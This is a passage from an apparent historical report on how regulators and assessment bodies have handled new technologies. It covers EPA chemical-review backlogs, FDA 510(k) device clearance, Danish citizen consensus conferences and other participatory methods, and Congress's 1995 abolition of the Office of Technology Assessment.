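EPA has rarely met the 90-day deadline under the new rule. GAO's 2023 audit found that EPA typically finished fewer than 10 per cent of full reviews on time between 2017 and 2022, while 53 to 90 per cent took at least 181 days. Officials did not regard most of these as missed deadlines, because companies had "voluntarily" agreed to suspend the review period. A company has little to gain by refusing, since it still cannot start production until EPA makes a decision.

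On 1 August 2025 EPA had 539 cases under review, made up of 427 full notices and 112 exemption requests. It had completed 216 full notices in all of fiscal 2024, including those that companies withdrew, so the 427 were about two years' work at that pace. Companies were responsible for some of the waiting, because in 133 of the 427 cases EPA could not continue its review until the company supplied information or signed an order.

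The total has changed little since then. *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, puts the backlog at 584 cases in January 2026 and 571 on 1 June. The American Chemistry Council calculated in late May that about 92 per cent of the new chemicals under review had passed the 90-day limit, and that 307 had waited more than a year.

A shortage of specialists explains part of the delay. In fiscal 2022, the office that reviews both new and existing chemicals had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff but thought it needed 374. In mid-2022, the division for new chemicals had only two human health assessors. When companies send information late, staff have to redo finished assessments. According to EPA figures, 80 of 258 assessments in the six months to March 2025 were reworked.

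The shortage also made reviews less consistent. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) found that 48 of 52 internal guidance documents were not final. The division said it lacked the staff to finish the guidance while keeping up with reviews. The inspector general's recommendations to fix this were still awaiting action in November 2025, according to the National Law Review.

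EPA announced in 2025 that it would move more than 130 experts to help review chemicals and pesticides, as a senator noted at a budget hearing (U.S. Senate, 2025). In Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chemicals Office Reorganization Carries Risk to Agency Goals*, David Fischer, a former deputy head of the chemicals office, doubted that more staff alone would help. He put more of the blame on how staff conducted the reviews, and said that the newcomers would need training. Bogardus (2026), in *DOGE dodge*, reported plans to hire dozens more people for the office, after thousands had left the agency in 2025. The backlog had changed little by June 2026, which suggests that the extra staff had not yet made much difference, though new reviewers may take a long time to become useful.

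#### What the reviews decided

Outright refusals are rare. EPA's statistics give these outcomes for the 2,321 full notices it completed under the 2016 law up to August 2025:

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EPA allowed the chemical without restrictions | 787 | 34% |
| EPA allowed it with restrictions | 1,036 | 45% |
| The company withdrew the notice | 475 | 20% |
| EPA prohibited the chemical or required tests first | 23 | 1% |

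A federal appeals court struck down nine of EPA's 23 refusals in 2024, so even that count is too high. The inspector general counted 3,830 completed reviews between June 2016 and November 2022 and reported that EPA had barred none of the chemicals from the market. But EPA restricted far more chemicals than it cleared unconditionally in its most recent decisions, and some companies probably withdrew a notice because they expected a bad result. The figures suggest that the system works mainly by changing how companies make and use a chemical.

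The delays may also protect older, more harmful products. Six of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed for its 2025 report said that slow reviews gave existing chemicals a competitive advantage. Industry groups told GAO during an earlier audit that new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace, so delays prolong people's exposure to the old ones. An environmental health group replied that the law exists to ensure thorough reviews, and that companies could speed them up by sending complete information at the start. GAO did not test whether the new chemicals were safer, so the extent of this harm is unknown.

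### Medical devices

Before 1976 most medical devices reached patients without FDA review. That year, as the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains, Congress created three classes of device, based on risk and how well controls after sale could manage it. Class I includes simple items such as bandages, Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as powered wheelchairs, and Class III includes heart valves and other devices whose failure could kill. Congress intended makers of Class III devices to prove safety and effectiveness before sale, usually with clinical trials.

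Most Class II devices that need review take a shorter route, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. The maker names a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and tries to show that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. FDA first checks whether the two have the same intended use, then whether they have the same technological features. A device with different features can still pass if the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and the maker's data show it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough, and most applications do not include a clinical trial.

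This arrangement lets FDA handle roughly 3,000 clearances a year. Congressional auditors examined more than 50,000 devices that companies had listed with the agency between 2003 and 2007. About 67 per cent were exempt from review before sale, 31 per cent had been cleared through the 510(k) route, and 1 per cent had received full approval. According to Policy & Medicine's *Institute of Medicine Report Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), more than 80 per cent of cleared devices were in Class II.

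In 2009, after problems with several cleared devices, FDA asked the Institute of Medicine whether the clearance process protected patients and encouraged innovation. The National Academies list an artificial hip, a patch for injured knees, surgical mesh and connectors for medical tubing among the devices that had caused concern.

In July 2011 the committee gave a harsher answer than FDA had probably expected. It found that the route lacked the legal basis to screen devices reliably for safety and effectiveness, and that no reform could make it do so. The committee advised FDA to spend its limited resources on a replacement that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterwards, as Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011) reports.

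The committee objected mainly to the logic of clearing devices by equivalence. A finding of equivalence shows that a new device resembles an old one, which is evidence of safety only if the old one is safe. Many of the original predicates were on sale before 1976, and nobody had systematically reviewed them. The committee did not claim that cleared devices were generally dangerous, and it lacked the data to say how often they harmed patients.

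FDA rejected the main recommendation on the day the report came out. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said the agency should not eliminate the route but was open to proposals for improving it. FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that the industry also opposed replacing it. FDA could point to the route's speed and to the many devices that patients used without trouble. These were fair arguments for its practical value, but they did not answer the committee's point about what a comparison can prove. Congress has kept the route, which remains the usual one for moderate-risk devices.

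### How regulators cope with volume

The three programmes use many of the same methods:

| Method | Recombinant DNA | New chemicals | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Stricter containment and more approvals for riskier experiments | Full notice or shorter exemption review | Three classes |
| Exemptions | Most laboratory experiments | Research, test marketing and low volumes, on conditions | Most Class I and some Class II devices |
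| Comparison | Behaviour of well-studied laboratory strains | Analogues and chemical categories | A predicate device |
| Deadline | None fixed for the early national reviews | 90 days, or 30 for low volumes | 90 days for a 510(k) review |
| Burden of proof | The researcher needs approval for listed experiments | Until 2016, EPA had to find a risk; now it must decide before manufacture | The maker must show equivalence |
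| Monitoring | Reports of accidents and side effects | New notices for significant new uses | Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions |

Risk tiers and exemptions save the most work because they remove whole groups of products from detailed review, but someone must first gather the knowledge to justify them. NIH could exempt most DNA experiments only after several years of research under stricter rules. A regulator that granted the same exemptions in 1975 would have been guessing, even if it guessed correctly.

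A deadline limits delay only if the regulator has enough staff to meet it. If it doesn't, what happens when time runs out depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the chemicals law before 2016, an overloaded agency let products through with less scrutiny, whereas under the present law it makes them wait. Making them wait is safer when new products are likely to be dangerous, but it can do harm when they would replace something worse.

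Monitoring after sale could in principle make up for a quick review. It works best when a harm appears soon and people can connect it to the product, as with an artificial hip that needs replacing after three years. It is much less effective for a chemical that slightly raises the risk of a common cancer, because the victims and their doctors cannot tell what caused it.

### Where comparison fails

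Comparing a new product with an older one costs less than testing it from scratch because it reuses existing test results. Whether those results apply depends on how closely the two products resemble each other in the properties that cause harm. Suppose EPA reviews a new nickel oxide for use in batteries. If other nickel oxides damage the lungs, staff have good reason to expect that this one may too. But if its crystal structure is also new, it may react with water quite differently from its closest analogues. A model built on known chemicals has the same weakness, which also affects newer machine predictions of toxicity.

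A product can also be new as a whole when all of its parts are familiar. The artificial hip that DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled in 2010 had a metal ball moving in a metal cup. FDA had cleared it without a clinical trial, and in some patients it released metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. Researchers later traced its predicates through 95 devices and more than 50 years. Some of these devices had gone out of use because too many patients needed them replaced, but they could still serve as predicates.

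Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose each new version of an implant is 5 per cent less durable than the one before, and the usual tests cannot detect so small a change. Every version looks equivalent to its predicate, yet after ten steps the implant has lost about 40 per cent of its original durability. Also comparing each version with the first would reveal the decline, but the 510(k) route does not generally require that.

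Regulators have slower routes for products with no close precedent. EPA can require tests or restrictions if it decides that it has too little information. FDA automatically places a device with no predicate in Class III, but since 1997 a maker has been able to ask for a lower class if the risk is low or moderate. If FDA agrees, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones.

These routes give companies a reason to present a new design as a familiar one. A device maker may tell a patent examiner that its invention is new and tell FDA that it is substantially equivalent to an old device. Both statements can be true, because the patent office judges originality without considering safety, and FDA does the reverse. But a reviewer who relies on the comparison with the old device has to notice when the new feature might injure a patient. FDA grants only a few dozen requests a year to classify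 devices without a predicate, so its staff get far less practice with such devices than with those that resemble something already on sale.

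## Citizen panels and assessment inside research, 1986 to the 2010s

A safety review can show that a product is unlikely to injure anyone, but not whether people want what it makes possible. The Office of Technology Assessment left that judgement to Congress and gave ordinary citizens little part in it. From 1987, Denmark convened small panels of citizens who studied a technology for several days, questioned experts in public and wrote their conclusions for parliament. Other reformers thought that even these panels came too late, and tried to raise wider concerns with scientists and engineers who were still designing the technology.

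### The Danish Board of Technology

The Danish parliament set up the Board of Technology in 1986 to inform public debate and advise politicians. According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, its founders also expected it to build on the action research of the 1970s, in which social scientists worked with the people they studied. Parliament replaced the temporary Board with a permanent one in 1995. The Board became a private foundation in 2012, after losing its state funding.

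The Board was small. Participedia's *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010) describes it as it was around 2001, with about 12 staff and a subsidy of 13 million kroner ($1.7 million) a year. That was less than a tenth of what Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment in its last year. The Board asked politicians, companies, organisations and citizens for topics, and received 172 suggestions for 2002. Its staff wrote two-page reports on about 20 candidates, to find out what others were already doing and whether the Board's methods would help, and the Board then took up six.

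The Danish Board of Technology's best-known method was the consensus conference, in which a panel of lay citizens studies a technology, questions experts in public and writes a joint report. Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, traces the model to meetings that the U.S. National Institutes of Health began in 1977, at which medical experts tried to settle disputes such as one over breast cancer screening. The Danes kept the format but replaced the panel of experts with lay citizens.

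The Board looked for subjects that were topical, depended on expert knowledge and raised unsettled questions of attitude, but were narrow enough for a panel to handle. Between 1987 and 2002 it held 22 conferences, each on a whole field rather than one product, such as food irradiation, infertility treatment, electronic surveillance or road pricing.

### A consensus conference, step by step

According to the Board's description, reproduced in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, staff wrote to perhaps 1,000 randomly selected adults. From those who wanted to take part, they chose 14 people of different ages, sexes, levels of education, occupations and regions.

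This did not make the panel representative of Denmark. People who give up several weekends to discuss technology probably differ from those who decline. The panel was also too small, since even a random group of 14 has about a one-in-two chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by 5 per cent of the population. Klüver (2025), who directed the Board, likewise describes the panel in *The Consensus Conference* as diverse rather than representative.

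Meanwhile the Board assembled a planning committee of six to eight specialists to keep the disciplines in balance. A science journalist often wrote the introductory material, which the committee had to approve before the panel saw it.

The panel then met for two preparatory weekends. Members got to know one another, learned the basics of the subject and wrote the questions for the conference, which gave them real control over the agenda. They also chose which experts to hear, but only from a list the planning committee had suggested, so the committee had a good deal of influence over which arguments reached them.

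The public part usually lasted three or four days. In the Board's three-day version, 12 to 15 experts answered the panel's questions in prepared talks on the first day. On the second morning the panel cross-examined them, and the audience could also ask questions. The panel then withdrew to write and usually had a first draft late that evening, which smaller groups reworked until everyone could accept the wording. Members did not vote. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation from 2026, describes agreement in this model as emerging from discussion, not from a majority or a bargain.

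On the last day the panel read its report to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts could correct factual errors but not change the panel's opinions. The Board then sent the report and the experts' papers to members of parliament.

The whole process took each citizen about eight days, spread over roughly three months, according to Hendriks (2005) in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*. Organisers needed 6 to 18 months to prepare. Hendriks puts the cost of one conference at $70,000 to $200,000, depending largely on travel and accommodation.

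A panel could approve some uses of a technique and reject others. According to an essay published by the Context Institute, a 1992 panel on the genetic engineering of animals found the creation of new pets "entirely unacceptable" but thought it ethical to use the same methods to develop a treatment for cancer. The panel was judging the technique's purpose, which a toxicologist could not have assessed from test results.

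Panels could also question the assumptions behind expert advice. In May 2003 the Board held a conference on environmental economics, including the practice of putting a money value on nature so that governments can weigh it against other costs and benefits. Economists had to defend their methods to the panel while other experts attacked those methods. For *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) followed the public sessions, analysed the documents and interviewed the project's coordinator. Blok thinks the economists failed to convince the citizens partly because they did not reflect on the values built into their work. Blok could not observe the panel's private discussions, so this explanation is based on what the citizens wrote and what the experts said in front of them.

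### What the Danish conferences changed

The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund gene technology on animals under a national research programme, and supporters of the method credit the panel with that decision. The timing is consistent with their claim, but Denmark had already passed a strict law on gene technology in 1986, so members of parliament may have been inclined to refuse the funding anyway.

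Two conferences in 1989 are said to have had similar influence. Parliament adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dried spices after a conference on food irradiation, and Denmark restricted the use of medical tests on job applicants after one on mapping the human genome. The Board described the restriction as a ban on genetic tests for employment or insurance, whereas Participedia describes it as a 1992 ban on requiring blood tests for employment and attributes it only partly to the conference.

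Parliament sometimes did what a panel wanted, but these cases do not show how often, because successes are more likely to be retold. Members of parliament had no duty even to consider a panel's report, and Hendriks notes that several Danish conferences had little or no direct effect on policy. Timing was a persistent problem, with some of the Board's reports reaching parliament years before it took up the issue and others a few months after it had decided.

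*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) was the most systematic attempt to measure the conferences' effects. Joss reviewed 13 conferences, surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post and interviewed some of them in depth. He also used a representative opinion poll to find out how many Danes had heard of the conferences.

Participedia reports figures from what is probably the same European study of Danish members of parliament. Three-quarters of members knew of consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13 per cent of those who knew of them, or about one in ten of all members, thought that they sometimes led to discussions, debates or initiatives in parliament, such as new laws or guidelines.

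Guston, who cites Joss's study, was more favourable, writing that the conferences had influenced party and parliamentary debate. Both readings could be right if members used the reports in debates that would have happened anyway. But both rest on politicians' opinions about influence, and members may not remember, or want to admit, where an idea came from.

There is better evidence that the conferences affected public debate. Hendriks, reviewing the research, concludes that they stimulated discussion across Denmark, mainly through the press but also through local meetings, some of which the Board paid for. Joss thought that citizen participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace their judgement. He expected it to work best in countries with a strong and articulate civil society, which Denmark had.

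Researchers who evaluated a Dutch conference found that both the panel and the audience had learned about the subject. Joss did not study what panel members got out of the process.

### The method abroad

By the early 2000s, organisers in 16 countries had held at least 50 consensus conferences. Most lacked the Danish Board's regular contact with a parliament. Museums, universities and campaign groups ran many of them, and Hendriks found little evidence that these conferences changed policy. Politicians and officials sometimes gained more respect for lay citizens but rarely changed their view of the technology.

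Britain's first conference, on plant biotechnology, took place in 1994. The Science Museum and a government research council brought together 16 lay people, who chose seven questions and debated them for three days before an audience. The conference cost £86,000, or about $150,000. With 18 months of preparation and a full-time press officer, the organisers obtained 128 press reports and 25 radio broadcasts. This coverage was a good result for public debate, but the counts don't show how many readers learned about plant biotechnology.

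#### The first US panel

Guston's evaluation of the first US conference is unusually detailed. The panel met at Tufts University, near Boston, in April 1997 to discuss telecommunications and democracy. Richard Sclove's Loka Institute helped organise the conference, which had a budget of about $64,000.

Volunteers called about 1,000 randomly chosen telephone numbers and found 125 people who might take part. Nine of the 15 panellists came from this group. The organisers found the other six through posters and community groups, to increase variety in race, age, education and computer use. They admitted that their recruitment probably favoured civic-minded people. The panellists received $100 a day and heard 16 experts, six of whom also sat on the project's 12-member steering committee.

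The organisers could not afford to keep all the experts for the whole conference. In *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, Sclove regretted that the panel therefore could not cross-examine them together, as Danish panels could, and challenge one expert with what another said.

Seven to nine months later, Guston's graduate students interviewed 37 people by telephone, including 14 of the 15 panellists and most of the experts and organisers. Guston sorted the effects into those on policy, on the thinking of officials and other influential people, and on what participants and the wider public learned.

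Nobody could name any effect the panel had on a law, regulation or budget. Congress had passed its main telecommunications law the year before, and the panel had chosen not to address the decisions still pending. Officials found its report too broad to use, since it covered internet access, education, rules for content and the governance of new technology. The panel had no official client, and its links to the federal government were mainly one congressman's aide and one official who handled relations with Congress.

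The panel had little effect on debate. A severe snowstorm kept a *New York Times* reporter away and filled the local news for days. None of the three congressional aides the students interviewed had learned anything about telecommunications from the panel. Some officials and foundations became curious about citizen panels as a method, but the projects they discussed were still unfunded when Guston wrote.

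The panellists themselves reported more:

| What the 14 panellists told the interviewers | Number |
|---|---|
| Would be very likely to join another panel | 14 |
| Had a better or different understanding of technological issues facing the country | 12 |
| Had advised family, friends or neighbours on the issues | 10 |
| Had learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications | 9 |
| Had learned about the policy process and citizens' role in it | 9 |
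| Were dissatisfied with the panel's report | 5 |
| Felt more able to influence public policy | 4 |

These answers are evidence that the panellists were satisfied and learned something, but nobody tested their knowledge before and after the panel. Of the 20 experts and organisers the students interviewed, only three said they had learned anything about telecommunications. Eleven said they had learned something about public participation, usually that lay people could make reasoned judgements, though many had already believed this.

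One committee member's complaint shows how hard it is to judge whether a panel has reached a good verdict. He had concluded from the expert talks that no evidence showed computers in schools improved learning, so buying them wasted money. The panel heard the same experts and recommended connecting every school. The citizens may have misunderstood the evidence or valued access to computers for reasons other than learning. Guston could not tell which, because he had no record of their private discussions.

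### Larger formats

A panel of 15 involves few people and is easy to dismiss as unrepresentative. An older German method, the planning cell, addressed this by involving more people. The sociologist Peter Dienel developed it in the early 1970s, mainly for town planning. In each cell, about 25 randomly selected people work through a four-day programme, mostly in groups of five. Several cells follow the same programme, and the organisers combine their results. In 2001 and 2002 the Bavarian government commissioned 18 cells with 425 citizens to advise on consumer protection after outbreaks of mad cow disease.

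Hendriks estimates that eight cells with about 200 people cost $180,000 to $240,000, not much more than an expensive consensus conference. The citizens give up some control, because the organisers and the funder choose the topics and speakers in advance, and no participant hears all the discussions behind the final report.

#### "GM Nation?"

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", which ran for about six weeks that summer alongside official reviews of the science and the economics. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire. There were about 675 meetings, and the organisers received nearly 37,000 completed questionnaires. More than half of the people who answered said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

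The organisers knew that an open debate would attract people with strong views, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue and divided them into ten discussion groups, which met twice. Their opinions were less settled at first. According to the official report, they became more worried about the risks as they learned more, although they also saw more possible benefits.

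Horlick-Jones and other university researchers evaluated the debate independently in *A Deliberative Future?* (2004). They drew on observation of the meetings, participant questionnaires, media coverage and a separate survey of 1,363 people across Britain. In the survey, 36 per cent opposed GM food and 13 per cent supported it, while many of the others took neither side. The researchers concluded that the debate had accurately reflected the general unease but had probably exaggerated the extent of outright opposition. They also thought the organisers had too little time and money, and had failed to attract enough people who were not already engaged.

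In March 2004 the government announced that it saw no scientific case for a complete ban on GM crops and would judge each one separately. It agreed in principle to one herbicide-tolerant maize, with conditions, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested. Field trials had found that the way farmers managed the GM beet and rape harmed wildlife more than conventional growing did, while the GM maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize. The decisions followed these results much more closely than the majority view in the debate. Bayer, the maize's maker, withdrew it a few weeks later, blaming the conditions, and it was never grown commercially in Britain.

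The debate may still have made ministers more cautious. But people had answered a broad question about whether they wanted the technology, while the government decided on particular crops based on their effects on health and the environment, so thousands more questionnaires would not have made the answers more relevant to those decisions.

#### World Wide Views

The Danish Board tried a different way of enlarging the process by working with partners abroad to develop World Wide Views, in which people in many countries discuss the same subject on the same day. The first round, on global warming, involved about 4,000 people in 38 countries in September 2009. A round on biodiversity followed in 2012 with about 3,000 people in 25 countries, and one on climate and energy in June 2015 with about 10,000 people in 76 countries.

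Most sites gathered around 100 people, whom local organisers chose to reflect the diversity of their country or region. Participants read or watched the same information, talked at small tables and then voted on fixed questions, so results could be compared across countries within hours. But participants could not choose the questions or cross-examine experts, and a single day gave them much less time to learn than the eight days of a consensus conference.

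The results are useful as evidence of what varied groups of people think after a day's discussion, but the totals do not represent world opinion. A site in a small country had about as many participants as one in a country with a hundred times the population, and people who spend a Saturday discussing climate policy probably care about it more than most people do.

In 2009 about nine in ten participants thought it urgent to reach a climate agreement at the UN summit in Copenhagen that December. Governments left the summit without a binding treaty. They reached an agreement in Paris in 2015, six months after the third round, but they had been negotiating it for years. There is little evidence that the votes changed any government's position.

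Scheufele (2011), in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?*, questioned whether public meetings are the right way to meet the need for participation in science policy. The record of the larger formats gives that doubt some support, because enlarging the audience did not bring more influence over decisions. The Danish panels that seem to have had some influence were small, but they reported to a parliament that was considering the subject and had a standing connection to the organisers.

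### Assessment during design

A citizen panel usually needs something definite to discuss, and by the time a technology is that definite, companies or governments may already have invested heavily in it. Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch policymakers and scholars developed from the 1980s, is meant to start earlier. In *TA Practices in Europe*, Ganzevles and van Est (2012) distinguish it from parliamentary assessment by its main target, the practice of research and development. Its users try to influence designs through many small choices instead of predicting final effects and then asking a legislature to respond.

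Schot and Rip set out three ways to do this in *The Past and Future of Constructive Technology Assessment* (1997). A government can demand a result that existing technology cannot deliver, as California did in 1990 when it required large carmakers to start selling cars without exhaust emissions. It can also protect a promising technology in a limited setting, such as a trial of electric vehicles in one town, so that designers learn from users before mass production. The third way is to bring designers together with users, regulators and critics while the design is still open.

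Later Dutch projects on nanotechnology, which involves engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, took the third route. Researchers wrote scenarios of how a technology might develop and used them in workshops with scientists, companies and officials. Participants could discover, for example, that a medical sensor would fail because hospitals had no way to pay for it, or that a regulator would want data that nobody planned to collect.

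This fits Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct. However, the companies that take part have their own interests and can use the discussions to make a product more acceptable without asking whether anyone needs it. Success is also hard to prove, because if a harmful design never appears, the engineers might have dropped it even without the workshop.

Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed an American version in *Real-time technology assessment* (2002). They wanted social scientists to work alongside a research programme from its start, on four tasks:

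- studying how society had responded to comparable technologies in the past
- mapping who was doing which research, and where it was heading
- following public opinion and press coverage as they changed
- working with scientists and the public to assess possible effects and choices

The results were to go back to the scientists while they could still change the direction of their research. From 2005 a centre at Arizona State University used federal money to apply the approach to nanotechnology. It also organised the 2008 National Citizens' Technology Forum, which linked lay panels in several states to discuss technologies for enhancing human abilities. Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, call this the first nationwide consensus conference in the United States and argue that it proved the method workable there. Showing that the method was workable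 does not show that it influenced research, which the centre's work in laboratories tests more directly.

#### Social scientists in laboratories

In the mid-2000s Erik Fisher, a scholar of science policy, tried the idea in a single engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. The laboratory worked with carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. Fisher joined the laboratory, attended its meetings and talked regularly with graduate researchers about decisions they were making. He described the work in *Ethnographic Invention* (2007).

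Fisher used a simple set of prompts to ask researchers what decision or opportunity they faced, what considerations mattered, what alternatives existed and what might follow from each. For example, a student choosing a catalyst would usually consider price and yield. After answering the questions, the student may also think about toxicity and waste, and then look for a catalyst that performs as well and is safer to handle. Fisher did not tell the researchers what to choose. He called the approach midstream modulation because it takes place between the decision to fund research and the decision to regulate its products.

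Fisher reported that the conversations made researchers more aware of the social side of their technical choices. Some researchers also changed their practices, such as their choice of materials, experimental set-up, safety measures and waste disposal. These changes were small and inexpensive and often suited the researchers' own aims, but changes of this kind become expensive once a factory exists.

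Fisher led a larger project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, which began in 2009. Ten doctoral students were to spend about 12 weeks in each of two laboratories, for a total of 20 laboratories in several countries. One of the students, Daan Schuurbiers, worked with biotechnology researchers in the Netherlands and Arizona. In *What Happens in the Lab* (2011), he reported that the conversations encouraged the researchers to reflect on the wider setting of their work as well as on their daily choices.

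There is fairly good evidence that these visits can change conversations and some laboratory habits, because observers in quite different laboratories recorded similar effects as they happened. The evidence on how large or lasting the effects are is much weaker. The social scientist who prompted a change usually also recorded it. The laboratories had agreed to take part, so their members were probably more open to such questions than most. Nobody chose at random which laboratories had a visitor, and 12 weeks is too short to learn whether the eventual products were safer or more useful.

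The method also requires a person who is about to make a choice. Fisher could ask a student why one catalyst looked better than another. If an AI system compares ten thousand catalysts overnight, a visitor cannot discuss most of those choices with anyone as they are made. The visitor would have to question the researchers earlier, when they decide what the system should optimise and which candidates it should reject.

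## Why some assessment offices were abolished and others survived, 1995 to 2012

All of these methods need an organisation with steady funding. The US Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the Danish government withdrew its grant to the Board of Technology in 2011. The Flemish parliament in Belgium closed its own institute in 2012. Similar bodies in Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the European Parliament kept their funding throughout.

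### The decision in Congress

In November 1994 the Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress for the first time in 40 years. Their House candidates had campaigned on the Contract with America, which included a pledge to cut Congress's own spending. Senate Republicans soon proposed closing the office. Their policy committee thought the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties, according to Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*

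Ron Packard, a California Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote Congress's own budget. Roger Herdman, the last director of the Office of Technology Assessment, told Congress he would accept a smaller budget, but on 8 June 1995 the subcommittee voted to eliminate the office, the American Institute of Physics reported. When Packard presented the bill to the House on 21 June, he said that equal cuts across the whole government would reduce the deficit by $133 billion in one year. Congress accounted for only about a tenth of one per cent of federal spending. Packard called the bill important "in a symbolic sense" (Congressional Record, 1995).

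Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired the board of the Office of Technology Assessment, tried to save its work by moving it to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million a year instead of $22 million. The House voted 228 to 201 to write his plan into an amendment by the Democrat Vic Fazio, but then rejected the amendment 214 to 213. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two members who were trying to vote, and the leaders agreed to cancel the result, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995).

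The House voted again on 22 June and approved the transfer by 220 to 204. Packard had argued that it would take money from the Library of Congress, which runs the Congressional Research Service, and stop a quarter of its cataloguing of new holdings. He added that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, also opposed the plan, as the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows.

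The Senate rejected a similar proposal to save the office on 20 July by 54 votes to 45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). A week later, negotiators from the two chambers dropped Houghton's transfer. They agreed with Harry Reid, a Democratic senator, that the office was "a luxury", according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report by an association of social scientists. The House had passed the transfer, although the Congressional Research Service later wrote that it "was not passed". The office closed on 29 September.

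### Duplication, delay and cost

Packard mainly objected that the office duplicated other agencies' work. He told the House that it had good professionals, but that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. Members had raised this complaint before the office existed, long before the Republican majority. In 1979 Jim Sasser, a Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee for Congress's budget, said he kept hearing it from colleagues.

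The agencies did sometimes study the same subject. In 1994 Congress asked the office for its own judgement of a plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers for the Social Security Administration, after GAO had already found problems with it. The second study was still useful, because Congress saved several hundred million dollars by working from the office's options, according to *Science and Congress*, Adam Keiper's mid-2000s history of the office in The New Atlantis.

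What Congress did next is better evidence against the charge. The Senate Appropriations Committee also wanted to close the office, but it opposed moving the work to the Congressional Research Service. It said the two agencies' purposes and methods were "quite different" and thought a merger would substantially harm the service. A service employee who had also spent time at the office told Keiper that the service used to call anything that took about two weeks a "major project". GAO was no better placed to take over, since the same bill began a two-year plan to cut it by a quarter. GAO did not start doing technology assessments until 2002. Congress therefore seems to have given up most of this work for several years rather than combined duplicate efforts.

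The complaint about delay had more substance, since the office's own reviewers had found that a full report took two years on average. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, later said that the office had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". A former staff member replied that it usually worked on slow-building problems rather than emergencies. Congress would return to such problems repeatedly, so a report that missed one vote could still help with the next.

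Delay alone cannot explain why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment but kept using the National Academies. The House Appropriations Committee named the Academies as one possible substitute, even though their reports usually took longer than the office's. Delay may have mattered indirectly, because a member who received a report after the vote had less reason to defend the people who wrote it.

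Closing the office saved little money. Its $22 million budget was about 1 per cent of what Congress spent on its own operations, and it made up roughly a tenth of the $206 million cut in the final bill (Congressional Record, 1995). Houghton's plan would have cut the office's budget by a third and kept most of its analysts.

Some supporters of closing the office cared more about setting a precedent than about saving money. According to the R Street Institute's *Fact Sheet*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepted that the office did "good work and useful work" but argued that ending it would make it far easier to eliminate other government functions. Harvard Ash Center (2024) likewise describes the closure as part of "a largely symbolic" effort to save money. These motives explain why Congress might prefer to abolish a whole agency instead of trimming several, but not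 why it chose this one.

### The missile-defence dispute

Many Republicans also thought the office favoured Democrats. In 1977 a Republican left its board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated it. The next director, Russell Peterson, stopped board members from placing their own aides on the staff. The most damaging dispute came in April 1984, when the office published a paper on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles.

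Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked at the office and later became defence secretary, wrote *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) under contract. The paper examined whether lasers and other beam weapons could destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch. A missile is easiest to hit while its engines are burning, before it releases several warheads and perhaps many decoys. The engines of the MX, a large American missile of the time, burned for about three minutes and carried it to a height of 200 kilometres.

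The Soviet Union could make that period much shorter. Studies for the US Defense Department had found that a missile about the size of the MX could finish burning in under a minute if it carried a quarter less payload. Its engines would stop only 80 to 90 kilometres up, where the atmosphere would protect it from some kinds of beam. An opponent could therefore weaken a very expensive defence by redesigning its missiles. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to guide national policy.

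The Defense Department asked the office to withdraw the paper, alleging many errors and false conclusions. Warner (1984) set out the critics' case in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, written for the Heritage Foundation. He complained that Carter had links to a group that campaigned against the programme, and that the office had released sensitive material without formal clearance. He also reported that several groups of experts had criticised the paper on technical grounds.

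Warner objected to the procedure as well. The office had issued the study as a background paper, which did not need the board's approval. The study had no advisory panel, and it cost $29,700, which was $300 below the limit on what the director could spend without asking the board. Senators and journalists still treated it as the office's official verdict. The director, John Gibbons, encouraged this by reading long passages from it to a Senate committee.

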